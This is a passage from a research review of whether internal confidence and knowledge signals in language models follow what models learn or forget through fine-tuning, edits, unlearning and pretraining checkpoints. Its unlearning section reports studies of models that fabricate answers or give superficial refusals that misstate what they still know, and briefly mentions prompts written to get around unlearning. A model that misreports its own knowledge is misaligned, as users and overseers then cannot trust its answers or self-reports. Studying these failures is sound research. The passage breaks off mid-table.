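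### Lost facts and new overconfidence

Learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones, including those needed to answer the control questions. Gekhman and colleagues first sorted questions by how well the model knew the answers. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right every time and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right.

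They then trained the model on unknown facts alone. When they stopped training early, at the point of best performance on a separate set of questions, accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6%. After 50 passes, when the model had learned the whole training set, accuracy was 55.8%. When they trained on highly known facts instead, for just as long, it was 98.4%.

Newer models behave in much the same way. After Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set was 78.0%. When they left out the unknown facts, it was 95.8%.

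Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a vector k for each name to a vector u for each answer. When training teaches the answer a for a new name, the score of any answer y for an old name changes by approximately

change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The angle brackets denote dot products, η is the learning rate, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the model's representations of the two names. Because these representations are similar, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece.

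To test this, the team gradually replaced parts of the invented names with random characters. The names' average similarity to real cities fell from 0.71 to 0.64, 0.58 and 0.45, and the loss of accuracy on real places fell with it, from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. This is a problem for experimenters, because the invented names that look most natural also reduce accuracy on real places the most.

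As a model learns about some people, it can also become more confident about people it has never encountered. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people and tested it on people left out of the training data. For those people, the best it could do was give each birthplace or employer a probability that matched how common it was. But as soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about the people it had never seen. It remained less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its confidence was still some indication of what it had learned.

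A signal can thus track what the model knows and still rise somewhat on questions the model wasn't taught. Requiring no change on those questions would wrongly rule out such a signal.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, most of the drop in performance on the old people came within about a hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly helped. When they fine-tuned on people the model had seen only rarely, there was no such drop, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

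Fine-tuning can make a model forget answers to the control questions, which distorts the before-and-after comparison. If a signal rises by 0.30 on the taught facts and falls by 0.15 on the control questions because of this forgetting, the difference-in-differences is 0.45, a third of which comes from forgetting. Researchers can address this by asking the control questions again after training and analysing those with unchanged answers separately. The forgotten questions also need their own analysis, because a model can lose the ability to give an answer without losing the information. Gottesman and Geva's patching results suggest that this happened for subjects whose KEEN scores stayed high.

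### Overconfidence from known facts

Training on known facts avoids most of this damage, but it can make a model overconfident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions, in six mixtures ranging from all unknown to all known. They measured the match between confidence and accuracy by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by confidence:

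ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident and 70% accurate in every band has an error of 0.20.

The error generally grew with the share of known questions. When training used only known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. By step 600, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers, and the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.77. When training used unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the AUROC at step 600 was 0.85.

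This result and the finding that unknown facts cause hallucinations can both be true. Gekhman and colleagues measured whether the model kept its old answers, while Wang, Shi and colleagues measured whether its confidence matched its accuracy. A model can forget facts and also lower its confidence about them to match. The tasks also differed, and learning to answer multiple-choice science questions may involve more than storing new facts.

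The finding makes it harder to use a copy trained on known facts as a control. If confidence on untaught questions rises by 0.10 in the copy that learned new facts and by 0.20 in the copy trained on known ones, subtracting the second copy's change from the first's would remove too much and could hide real tracking. It is safer to compare taught and untaught questions within each copy first, and then compare the copies.

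### Damage from repeated edits

Small edits can add up to a confidence problem that ordinary accuracy tests miss. In Anand's comparison of remembered answers with those in documents, all the test facts were ones that the edits never touched. The measure was

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

The further M is from zero, the more confident the model's choice. Anand ranked the choices by confidence, then supposed the model answered only the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The share it answers is the coverage, and the error rate among those answers is the risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

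Suppose a model makes four choices and one is wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong choice has the lowest confidence, the risk is 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 as coverage increases, an average of about 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the risk is 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, an average of 0.52.

After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the area had risen by 0.107. When Anand instead added random changes to the same layers of the original model, matching the size of the edits in each layer, the area rose by only 0.005, so the amount of change to the weights can't explain the harm.

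Comparing the edits with random changes of the same size doesn't rule out general damage, since the random changes may be less destructive. Anand therefore made the random changes stronger until the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell from 63% to 37%. The area then rose by 0.088, still less than after the edits, which had left the MMLU score unchanged. However, the edits did make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

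Another control used the same editing procedure but paired each fact with another fact's answer. In a more aggressive LoRA setup, 100 of these scrambled edits narrowed the spread of M about as much as 100 real ones. Anand concluded that the fine-tuning procedure caused the narrowing and left that setup out of the main results.

This kind of damage is more likely to hide tracking than to create a false appearance of it. After many edits, a signal may rank answers badly even if it responds to each new fact. The size of the effect is uncertain. On a Mistral model, three runs with the same 1,000 edits in different orders raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149.

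General ability needs checking too. In three of Anand's five pairings of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell to chance after 1,000 edits, while the usual measure of editing success remained perfect.

### An experiment to separate these effects

One experiment could test for most of these effects together. It would start with 600 invented people, each with a randomly chosen home town, divided at random into three groups of 200:

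- Taught people appear in varied documents that mention their home towns.
- Named-only people appear equally often, in documents of the same length that don't say where they live.
- Unmentioned people don't appear at all.

The model trains on the documents about the first two groups together, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. It gets the same question about every person's home town before and after training. If individual changes in the signal have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two groups of 200 will have a standard error of about 0.025, small enough to detect an effect of 0.10.

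A second copy of the model trains for the same number of steps on documents about facts it already knows. A third trains on false claims about real people whose birthplaces the original model gets right, such as a wrong birthplace for a famous footballer. Each copy needs at least five runs, since Anand's three Mistral runs were too few to measure the size of an effect. Each run should use a new random division of the people and a new order of documents.

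The explanations predict different changes in the signal:

| What the signal reflects | Taught people | Named-only people | Unmentioned people | Invented people, after training on known facts | Real people, after training on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the right answer | Rises with accuracy | No change | No change | No change | Falls |
| Having a stored answer, true or false | Rises | No change | No change | No change | Stays high |
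| Familiar names | Rises | Rises equally | No change | No change | Stays high |
| A habit of answering | Rises | Rises equally | Rises equally | Rises | Stays high or rises |
| A constant shift | Changes | Changes equally | Changes equally | May change by a different amount | May change by a different amount |

The false claims test whether a signal follows the truth or only what the model has learned. A fall on those questions would be surprising, because the model would have to retain some sign that its new answer is wrong. If the signal stays high on them but, in the first copy, rises only for the taught people, it probably reflects whether the model has an answer stored. Zucchet and colleagues found overconfidence about unseen people, so "no change" is a simplification, and the comparison between groups matters more than any single change.

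Researchers should run the experiment with both a frozen and a retrained probe. The frozen probe would be trained on the original model, using questions about real people, and checked after each run on questions whose answers did not change. The other probe would be retrained on half the people in each group and tested on the rest. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the wording of a question doesn't reveal whether a new person belongs to the taught group. If the retrained probe still separates taught from named-only people, it must be detecting something that training put into the model.

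If only the retrained probe separates the two groups, the frozen probe's performance on the unchanged questions will show whether drift is to blame.

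## Does the signal fall when knowledge is removed by unlearning?

Unlearning can sharply lower a model's accuracy on the target questions, but knowledge-awareness signals don't reliably fall with it. In the main study of known-name features, the signal fell only partly when the model stopped answering correctly. Unlearned models also seldom reply "I don't know" unless they are trained to. These results are hard to interpret because a signal that stays high may accurately reflect knowledge the model still stores.

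### What a correct signal would do

Suppose a model used to say that an invented writer was born in Lisbon but no longer does after unlearning. Unlearning may have removed the fact from the weights. It may have left the fact there but stopped the model from using it, as seems to have happened in Gottesman and Geva's patching experiment. Or it may have taught the model to reply "I don't know" to any question about this writer, whatever it has stored.

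| What unlearning did | A signal of stored information | A signal that predicts the coming answer | A reply of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the fact | Should fall | Should fall | Correct |
| Suppressed the fact | Should stay high | Should fall | Correct about what the model can answer, wrong about what it stores |
| Taught the model to refuse | Should stay high | Should fall only where the model refuses | Uninformative, because the training supplied the words |

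A signal that stays high after suppression does not track the knowledge state, even if it correctly detects stored information. Tests after refusal training should also include multiple-choice questions. If the model still picks the correct answer, Lisbon, from a list of four cities, it can produce the answer in that format, and a signal that falls on that question is wrong.

### Known and unknown names after unlearning

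Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how unlearning affects the known-name and unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues discovered. They used Ferrando and colleagues' scoring method, which takes the share of known names on which a feature is active and subtracts the share of unknown names on which it is active. They counted features scoring above 0.4 as known-name features and those scoring below −0.4 as unknown-name features. The unknown names included invented authors from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark.

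The team tried to make the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B forget 100 of the 200 famous people in RWKU, a dataset with 13,131 test questions. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to passages about each person, to the full name, and to only the last token of the name. To limit the loss of other knowledge, they stopped training before accuracy on questions about other people fell by more than 10%.

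At that point, the models could still answer most of the questions. Llama's accuracy on the people it was trained to forget fell from 81.1% to between 65.5% and 69.1% with gradient ascent, and to between 69.3% and 75.4% with NPO. To study models that had stopped answering, the team trained models to forget 20 people, stopping when accuracy on those people reached zero or after 200 passes.

In these models, gradient ascent made the known-name features fire somewhat less often on the forgotten names, but it didn't make the unknown-name features fire more. Yamashita and colleagues also translated the activation at the end of each name into its 50 most likely words, and measured what share came from passages about that person. Gradient ascent barely changed this share. They conclude that the models still recognise the people internally.

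That is plausible, but the features may only show that the name is familiar, and it isn't obvious why gradient ascent would make a famous name unfamiliar to the model. The count of related words is better evidence that some information about the person remained, but it doesn't come close to showing that the model stored the answers to particular questions.

The partial fall in the known-name features is also ambiguous. The team warns that pushing gradient ascent this far badly damages other knowledge, so the fall could be part of that general damage. We can't subtract the change for people the models were meant to remember, because the team reports these features only for people the models were meant to forget.

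### When the training loss contains the signal

Yamashita and colleagues' own method trains the features directly. For the last token of the person's name, it minimises

L = Σ_known max(z + c, 0) + Σ_unknown max(c − z, 0)

where z is the feature's value before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero, and c is 1. A known-name feature with a value of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and it stops adding anything once it falls to −1. An unknown-name feature adds to the loss until it reaches +1. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum, so training has a natural place to stop.

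The method lowered accuracy on the forgotten people more than the other methods did, to 46.8% for Llama and 57.1% for Gemma, and had little effect on accuracy for other people. The known-name features fell and the unknown-name features rose, as the loss required.

This change is not evidence that the features follow knowledge, because the training would move the measured features even if the model kept every fact. The team checked the five highest-scoring features of each kind in every layer, using the same score that had selected the features to train. The related-word count also fell. That is more informative because the count isn't in the loss, but it comes from the same activation vector that the loss alters.

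The early-stopped Llama model also kept many of its answers. Its accuracy fell from about 80% on both plain questions and prompts written to get around unlearning to 37.9% on the plain questions and 56.3% on the other prompts. At least some of the loss in accuracy on plain questions was therefore suppression.

The reverse question is whether marking a name as unknown makes a model lose its answers. A comparison with RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction, gives a mixed result. Applied to the last token of the name, RMU lowered Llama's accuracy by 24 points, compared with 34 for the feature method. Much of the effect on Llama may therefore come from disturbing the name's activations in any direction. On Gemma, RMU lowered accuracy by only 5 points and the feature method by 23, so the direction seems to matter more there.

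*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It measures the probability that a model gives to words linked with the forgotten person during the first ten steps of its answer, divided by the original model's probability. These words can include parts of the person's name, which the paper's own unlearning method directly penalises during training. A low ratio after that method therefore partly reflects the training target.

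Their measurements of other methods avoid this circularity. One of these, ReGLU, reduced the share of answers naming the forgotten person to 1.52%, while the linked words became 13 times as probable as in the original model. ReGLU also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the rise may reflect damage as well as surviving knowledge.

### Why unlearned models seldom reply "I don't know"

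A model that has lost an answer could still be useful if it recognised the gap. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested for this with a set of honesty measures. Some apply to knowledge the model should keep, such as whether it later calls its own answer reasonable. For the forgotten topic, they measured how often the model refuses or expresses uncertainty, and whether it keeps to that when asked "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They multiply the two:

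refusal after two rounds = refusal rate × share of refusals that survive the follow-up

The main experiments used Zephyr 7B, a chat model from 2023, and a set of questions on hazardous biology. The model refused 1.85% of the questions before RMU, 1.36% after RMU and 0.19% after the follow-up. RMU removed most of the model's measured accuracy on the topic, but the model usually made up an answer instead of refusing.

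RMU's loss probably explains this. It pushes the model's activations toward a random direction, and nothing makes that direction resemble the model's state when it is given an unanswerable question. The model then can't use its old knowledge, but it also lacks whatever internal pattern would lead it to decline.

Gu and colleagues tested whether changing the direction would help. They gave the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a named stranger has, with instructions to admit ignorance. They averaged its activations from just before each reply and trained the activations for the forgotten topic towards that average. The refusal rate rose to 60.86%, with 45.42% remaining after the follow-up.

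This fits the explanation, but the direction alone isn't enough. When the team applied the same step to a model that had not gone through RMU first, the refusal rate was only 2.43% and accuracy stayed at about 65%. The successful version also trained the model towards a refusal state on this topic, so its refusals don't show that it detects missing knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, it selected "I don't know" at most 7% of the time, although it refused most open questions on the same topic.

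Refusal training without RMU comes closest to the case where a model declines questions that it can still answer. Gu and colleagues report the following for a model with eight billion parameters, which their paper identifies as Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another:

| | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 71.09% | 70.70% |
| Refusal rate on open questions | 5.92% | 15.01% |
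| Refusals that survive the follow-up | 94.12% | 35.46% |
| Refusal after two rounds | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The training more than doubled the refusals but barely changed accuracy, and the extra refusals all disappeared after one follow-up question. Gu and colleagues read this as a sign that the refusals were superficial.

The training replies, however, declined to discuss the topic, and many didn't claim ignorance. A model trained to decline this way may correctly answer "no" when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know. The result shows that refusals can be separate from knowledge, but the follow-up doesn't cleanly measure whether the model misreported what it knew.

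### "I don't know" as the last option

Multiple-choice questions with an added "I don't know" option seem to avoid the problem of interpreting refusals. Gu and colleagues initially always put this option last. The original eight-billion-parameter model chose it 12.14% of the time and the NPO version 71.01%, which looks as if the model recognized that it had lost knowledge.

They then replaced the words of the last option with an unrelated sentence, "I like the weather in California." The original model chose it 2.36% of the time, compared with 71.12% for the NPO version, so the NPO version preferred the last option because of its position, not because of ignorance.

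In another experiment, they placed the extra option at random among the five positions:

| Version | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the weather sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% | 6.18 points |
| Refusal training | 22.36% | 19.61% | 2.75 points |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% | 2.81 points |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 19.71% | 17.88% | 1.83 points |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% | 1.59 points |
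| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 20.77% | 19.87% | 0.90 points |

Choosing at random would give 20%. Every unlearned version chose "I don't know" more often than the original did, but it also chose the weather sentence far more often. The difference between the two columns is the part of the "I don't know" rate that depends on what the words mean, and it was largest in the original model.

The unlearned models mostly failed to rule out a remark about California as an answer to a biology question, which someone with no knowledge of biology could do. Unlearning had therefore damaged their ability to use the options as well as their knowledge of the topic. The damage from NPO was general, as the NPO version of Zephyr gave 53 correct answers on a test of general knowledge, compared with 1,591 for the original. The RMU version gave 1,597, so its damage seems to have been limited to questions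 on the unlearned topic.

Gradient ascent and NPO could also raise a signal based on the probability of the model's own answer, even as the model loses the right answer. Gu and colleagues found that after these methods, the model put nearly all its probability on a few tokens at the start of its reply, often irrelevant ones. This can happen because the methods penalise the old answer without specifying a new one, so the model can lower the loss by making some arbitrary token very probable.

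### Confidence in the forgotten fact and its neighbours

Asking a model to judge a stated fact gives a finer measure than counting refusals. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turned each fact into a question with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and computed the entropy of the model's probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy (H) is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and about 1.58 when it splits the probability equally among the three. A fact counted as retained if the model chose "Yes" and H was at most 1. Requiring a "Yes" matters because unlearning can make a model confidently deny a fact. Entropy is then low, so a signal based on entropy alone would treat the fact as known.

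One of the facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's entropy on this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so the fact looked forgotten. But the model still accepted two related claims with fairly low entropy, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.441). A second language model, acting as a judge, could infer the original fact from these claims.

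To measure how common this is, the team chose 200 facts for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The judge rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the model's remaining beliefs supported each fact. The unlearning score was the average proportional fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 scores 0.6. In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower when the rating covered related facts as well as the target. The most effective method for Qwen trained on plain sentences scored 0.715 on the target alone and 0.516 with related facts.

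The judge made the inference, so these results don't establish that the unlearned model could make it. If the model can't connect the related facts itself, its confidence in the target should fall. The study is better evidence that removing one fact leaves others from which someone could infer the one removed.

In the Brookfield example, uncertainty also rose on two related facts that the training had not directly targeted. Their entropies started at 0.134 and 0.110 and rose by 0.378 and 0.331, each more than a third of the target's rise of 0.875. This is a single example, though, and supporting facts aren't ideal controls.

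The form of the unlearning text made a large difference. When gradient ascent on all of Llama's weights used plain sentences, the score on the targets was 0.157, and the model kept 95% of its answers about neighbouring facts that played no part in the inference. Training on the same "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" questions as the test raised the score to 0.796, but the model kept only 26% of its neighbouring answers. Wei, Niu and colleagues point out that training on questions directly targets outputs such as "Yes". A general push away from "Yes" would lower this confidence signal even if the model had forgotten nothing.

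*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) later used the same kind of confidence on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. It rescaled the model's answer probabilities on facts with known truth values, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.144 to 0.062. Unlearning could make such a rescaling less accurate, so a study that tracks confidence should recheck it after unlearning, on facts that the training did not target.

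### The missing comparison with a model that never knew

The clearest test would be to train a probe for knowledge on the original model, freeze it, and apply it to both the unlearned model and a model that never trained on the facts. No published study appears to have done all of this, although several have done parts of it.

Some studies recover the forgotten answers themselves. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. On easy questions with two options, probes found the right answer in its activations as accurately as in the original model's. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a decoder to write out answers from each layer. In one example from news articles, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder produced the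 correct answer, 2005, from an earlier layer.

These results are evidence of suppression, but a probe for the answer is different from a signal of whether the model knows it. Each unlearned model also had a new decoder, so the results can't show whether a signal found before unlearning would have fallen. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tests probes on passages left out of their training, after suppression by methods that include gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. But its probes detect memorised text, and its measurement doesn't use a model that never saw the passages.

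Such a reference model matters because a probe's accuracy can stay above zero even after complete removal. In image classifiers, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that a probe recognised the forgotten class with 98.2% accuracy in the original network and 45.1% in one retrained without that class. Without the retrained network for comparison, a reader could mistake a score of 45.1% after unlearning for a failure to forget.

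Comparison with a reference can also mislead if the test reuses the wording from unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared the probability that unlearned models assigned to facts with the level expected if they had never learned them. Some models matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. On reworded versions, however, their probabilities were above the expected level by an average of 2.82 nats, a factor of about 17. A study of signals should therefore include wordings that the unlearning never used.

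Suitable reference models already exist. TOFU contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses released models that were trained on the benchmark without the authors to be forgotten. However, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that such a model still answers a considerable share of questions about the missing authors correctly, perhaps because the invented biographies resemble one another. Hubble's standard models could also serve as references for its inserted biographies.

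The frozen probe's fall could then be measured against the reference:

share of expected fall = (before − after) / (before − never trained)

If the probe's average score is 0.80 before unlearning, 0.65 after it and 0.30 in the reference model, the score has fallen by 0.15 out of a possible 0.50, or 30%. The same calculation applies to accuracy. If accuracy has fallen to the reference level while the probe's score has fallen by only 30%, the score does not track what the model can produce.

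Retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts, as Deeb and Roger did, would help explain why the probe's output stayed high. If accuracy on the other forgotten facts returns, the probe may have been detecting stored information rather than responding to the name or the type of question.

TOFU could also be used to test whether the signal follows individual facts or only the familiarity of the author's name. Researchers could randomly choose ten of each author's 20 questions for unlearning and keep the other ten. The name is equally familiar in both sets, so a signal that reflects only the name should change equally on both, while one that follows individual facts should fall further on questions the model can no longer answer. Unlearning would probably damage some of the answers meant to stay, as it did in Hubble, so the analysis would have to group questions by whether the model can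 still answer them as well as by whether they were targeted.

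## Does a signal learned at one checkpoint follow knowledge at later ones?

A confidence signal trained on early checkpoints usually still ranks right answers above wrong ones at later checkpoints. It does worse on questions whose answers changed in between, which are the ones that test whether it follows knowledge. The fullest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared several signals across the pretraining of three open models. Most signals tracked the changes better than chance, but scoring the newer answers with an older checkpoint often worked as well or better.

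### The experiment

Wang and colleagues used Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, which comes from an open-source project. For the Olmo models, they trained signals on checkpoints 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining and tested them at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. Marin had six checkpoints, so they trained on the first three and tested on the last three. From the first checkpoint to the last, accuracy on trivia rose from 51.9% to 65.6% for Olmo 3 7B and from 65.9% to 76.5% for Marin.

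The questions came from TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy, with about 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing from each. Another 2,719 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, were used only for testing. Every prompt included five worked examples, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers.

One signal was answer agreement. For each question, the team searched for up to ten of a checkpoint's most probable answers, grouped those with the same meaning and added up the probabilities in each group. The largest total was the checkpoint's confidence. If a checkpoint gives "JFK" a probability of 0.4 and "John F. Kennedy" 0.3, its confidence in Kennedy is 0.7. This method involves no training, so it works the same way at every checkpoint.

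Pretrained checkpoints are poor at stating a confidence when asked, so the team also trained a LoRA adapter to do it. The prompt shows a question with a proposed answer and asks for a digit d from 0 to 9. The confidence is the average digit, weighted by the model's probability for each and scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

confidence = (1/9) × Σ d × P(d)

The team trained a single adapter on all the early checkpoints together, then attached it unchanged to the later ones. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" adapter in the same way on the later checkpoints, still using the training questions. The oracle doesn't have to generalise to new checkpoints, so its lead over the early adapter is an estimate of how much performance is lost by generalising to them.

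### Why a high overall score misleads

The table gives each signal's AUROC on all test questions, then on the contrast sets, which contain only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another incorrectly.

| Model and dataset | Answer agreement | Early adapter | Oracle adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 / 0.733 | 0.880 / 0.748 | 0.890 / 0.795 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 / 0.741 | 0.871 / 0.821 | 0.888 / 0.855 |
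| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 / 0.823 | 0.834 / 0.806 | 0.901 / 0.840 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 / 0.760 | 0.834 / 0.759 | 0.890 / 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 / 0.808 | 0.860 / 0.688 | 0.898 / 0.827 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 / 0.754 | 0.860 / 0.757 | 0.894 / 0.840 |

For Marin on Jeopardy, agreement scores almost the same as the oracle across all questions (0.886 and 0.890) but much lower on the contrast sets (0.760 and 0.825), so comparing only their overall scores would miss the gap.

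The copy baseline, which reuses an early checkpoint's confidence for all later ones, helps explain this. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85 on all questions in every test, but exactly 0.5 on the contrast sets. For Marin on Jeopardy, copied agreement scores reached an AUROC of 0.831 on all questions, and their margin over chance was 86% of that of fresh scores.

Adjusting the confidences to match accuracy more closely doesn't help either. For Olmo 3 7B on trivia, this cut the calibration error of the agreement scores from 0.069 to below 0.02, but their AUROC on the contrast set stayed at 0.73.

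The contrast-set AUROC can mislead too, because the later checkpoint is usually the one that answers correctly. A rule that always favours the later checkpoint scores 0.783 on Marin's trivia questions and 0.627 on Olmo 3 7B's. This difference probably explains much of why agreement scores higher on Marin (0.823) than on Olmo (0.733). On the balanced sign metric, where that rule scores 0, agreement does slightly worse on Marin (0.263) than on Olmo (0.297).

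If we ignore ties, a balanced score of 0.263 means the checkpoint with the right answer has the higher confidence about 63% of the time. For the oracle adapters, this rate was between 67% and 75%.

### Using an old checkpoint as the judge

A stricter test compares each signal with its surrogate, which is made by having an early checkpoint rate the later checkpoints' answers using only what it already knew. The table gives balanced sign scores.

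| Model and dataset | Agreement | Its surrogate | Early adapter | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.297 | 0.211 | 0.333 | 0.318 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.333 | 0.309 | 0.476 | 0.444 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.263 | 0.277 | 0.227 | 0.318 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.331 | 0.515 | 0.397 | 0.504 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.362 | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.290 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.320 | 0.312 | 0.399 | 0.417 |

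Agreement beats its surrogate in four of the six rows, and the early adapter does so in only two. Wang and colleagues instead count wins by AUROC, which gives five for agreement and three for the adapter. Both extra wins are on Marin's trivia questions, where always favouring the later checkpoint works better than it does anywhere else. The adapter's AUROC there is 0.806, hardly better than the 0.783 from that rule, which ignores the question.

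On Jeopardy, Marin's early checkpoint with the adapter attached judged the later checkpoints' answers with an AUROC of 0.843 on the contrast sets, higher than the oracle's 0.825. The oracle's score is therefore not an upper limit for a judge. The paper suggests that the old checkpoint provides a third opinion when two checkpoints disagree. Wrong answers tend to differ between checkpoints, so a third opinion is more likely to favour the right one.

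A signal that does worse than the surrogate may still track new knowledge, but noisily. The best evidence of tracking is for agreement on the two Olmo models, particularly on trivia. Training affects agreement fairly directly, because learning an answer makes it more probable. But this doesn't guarantee success on the contrast sets. The score is the probability of each checkpoint's own top answer, so the wrong checkpoint must also give its answer a lower probability than the right checkpoint gives its own.

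*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It argues that ordinary next-token training should make a model's probabilities for different answers match how often those answers are right, provided the model can easily predict what kinds of answer it will give. Pretraining continues at every checkpoint, so agreement should stay roughly calibrated without extra work. This prediction does not extend to models that have gone through reinforcement learning, so the Olmo results may not carry over to finished chat models.

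### Biomedical questions

The adapters were much less useful on the biomedical questions in BioASQ. On Olmo 3 7B, the contrast-set AUROC of the oracle trained on trivia fell from 0.795 on new trivia questions to 0.691 on BioASQ. The early adapter's fell from 0.748 to 0.680, so most of the oracle's advantage disappeared. On Marin, the oracle trained on Jeopardy scored 0.539, below the early adapter's 0.694.

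Poor transfer doesn't fully explain the drop, because agreement, which involves no training, also fell on Olmo 3 7B, from 0.733 to 0.602. Biomedical questions therefore seem harder to judge with any of these signals.

One apparent exception is the early Marin adapter trained on trivia, which had a contrast-set AUROC of 0.781 on BioASQ. Judging by the numbers of answers gained and lost, always favouring the later checkpoint would score about 0.78 on those questions. The adapter's balanced sign score was 0.102.

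### What an adapter learns from one checkpoint

Wang and colleagues suspect that many ways of estimating confidence work equally well on one checkpoint, but only some keep working as the model changes. Several further experiments on Olmo 3 7B support this.

They first trained a separate adapter on each checkpoint and tested it on the others, using all the trivia questions. The adapter from the 10% checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final checkpoint, close to the 0.885 of the adapter trained there. This is surprising given how much the weights had changed between the two checkpoints: their cosine similarity was 0.37, where identical weights would give 1. The final checkpoint's adapter had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint, compared with 0.860 for the adapter trained there.

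They suggest this happens because features formed early in training tend to survive, while later training adds new ones. An early adapter can use only features that will probably still be there later, but a late adapter may depend on some that didn't exist at the 10% checkpoint. To check this, they trained ten adapters per checkpoint from different random seeds and measured how much the resulting activations differed on the same question. In all 32 layers, the differences tended to be larger at later checkpoints. That fits the explanation, but the measure would also grow if activations became larger during training.

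These scores were on all questions, and a signal that tracked only question difficulty would also transfer well to later checkpoints, so good forward transfer isn't by itself evidence that a signal tracks knowledge.

Another experiment tested whether an adapter could work on one checkpoint and fail on the next. The team trained a single adapter on two checkpoints, with correct labels for the earlier one and random labels for the later one. Its AUROC generally fell sharply on the later checkpoint, with no loss on the earlier one. A good score at one checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee a good score at the next. An adapter's behaviour can also depend on which checkpoint it is attached to, so an adapter trained on several could learn that the later ones are usually right.

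### Training on several checkpoints

Training on several checkpoints should make an adapter less likely to rely on the quirks of any one. Fu and colleagues similarly trained one judgement across several stages of fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the early adapter trained on several checkpoints generally matched or beat one trained on a single early checkpoint.

On Marin's trivia questions, training on several checkpoints raised the early adapter's contrast-set AUROC from 0.642 to 0.806, one of the largest gains. Its balanced sign score rose only from 0.221 to 0.227, so nearly all of the improvement came from favouring later checkpoints. The benefit was more convincing on Jeopardy, where the balanced score rose from 0.240 to 0.397 for Marin and from 0.315 to 0.399 for Olmo 3 32B. Olmo 3 7B gained almost nothing on trivia.

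A joint adapter sees more answers as well as more sets of weights. To separate these two benefits, the team trained four versions of the oracle for Olmo 3 7B:

| How the oracle was trained | Contrast-set AUROC, trivia | Balanced sign, trivia | Balanced sign, Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all checkpoints, each with its own answers | 0.795 | 0.379 | 0.506 |
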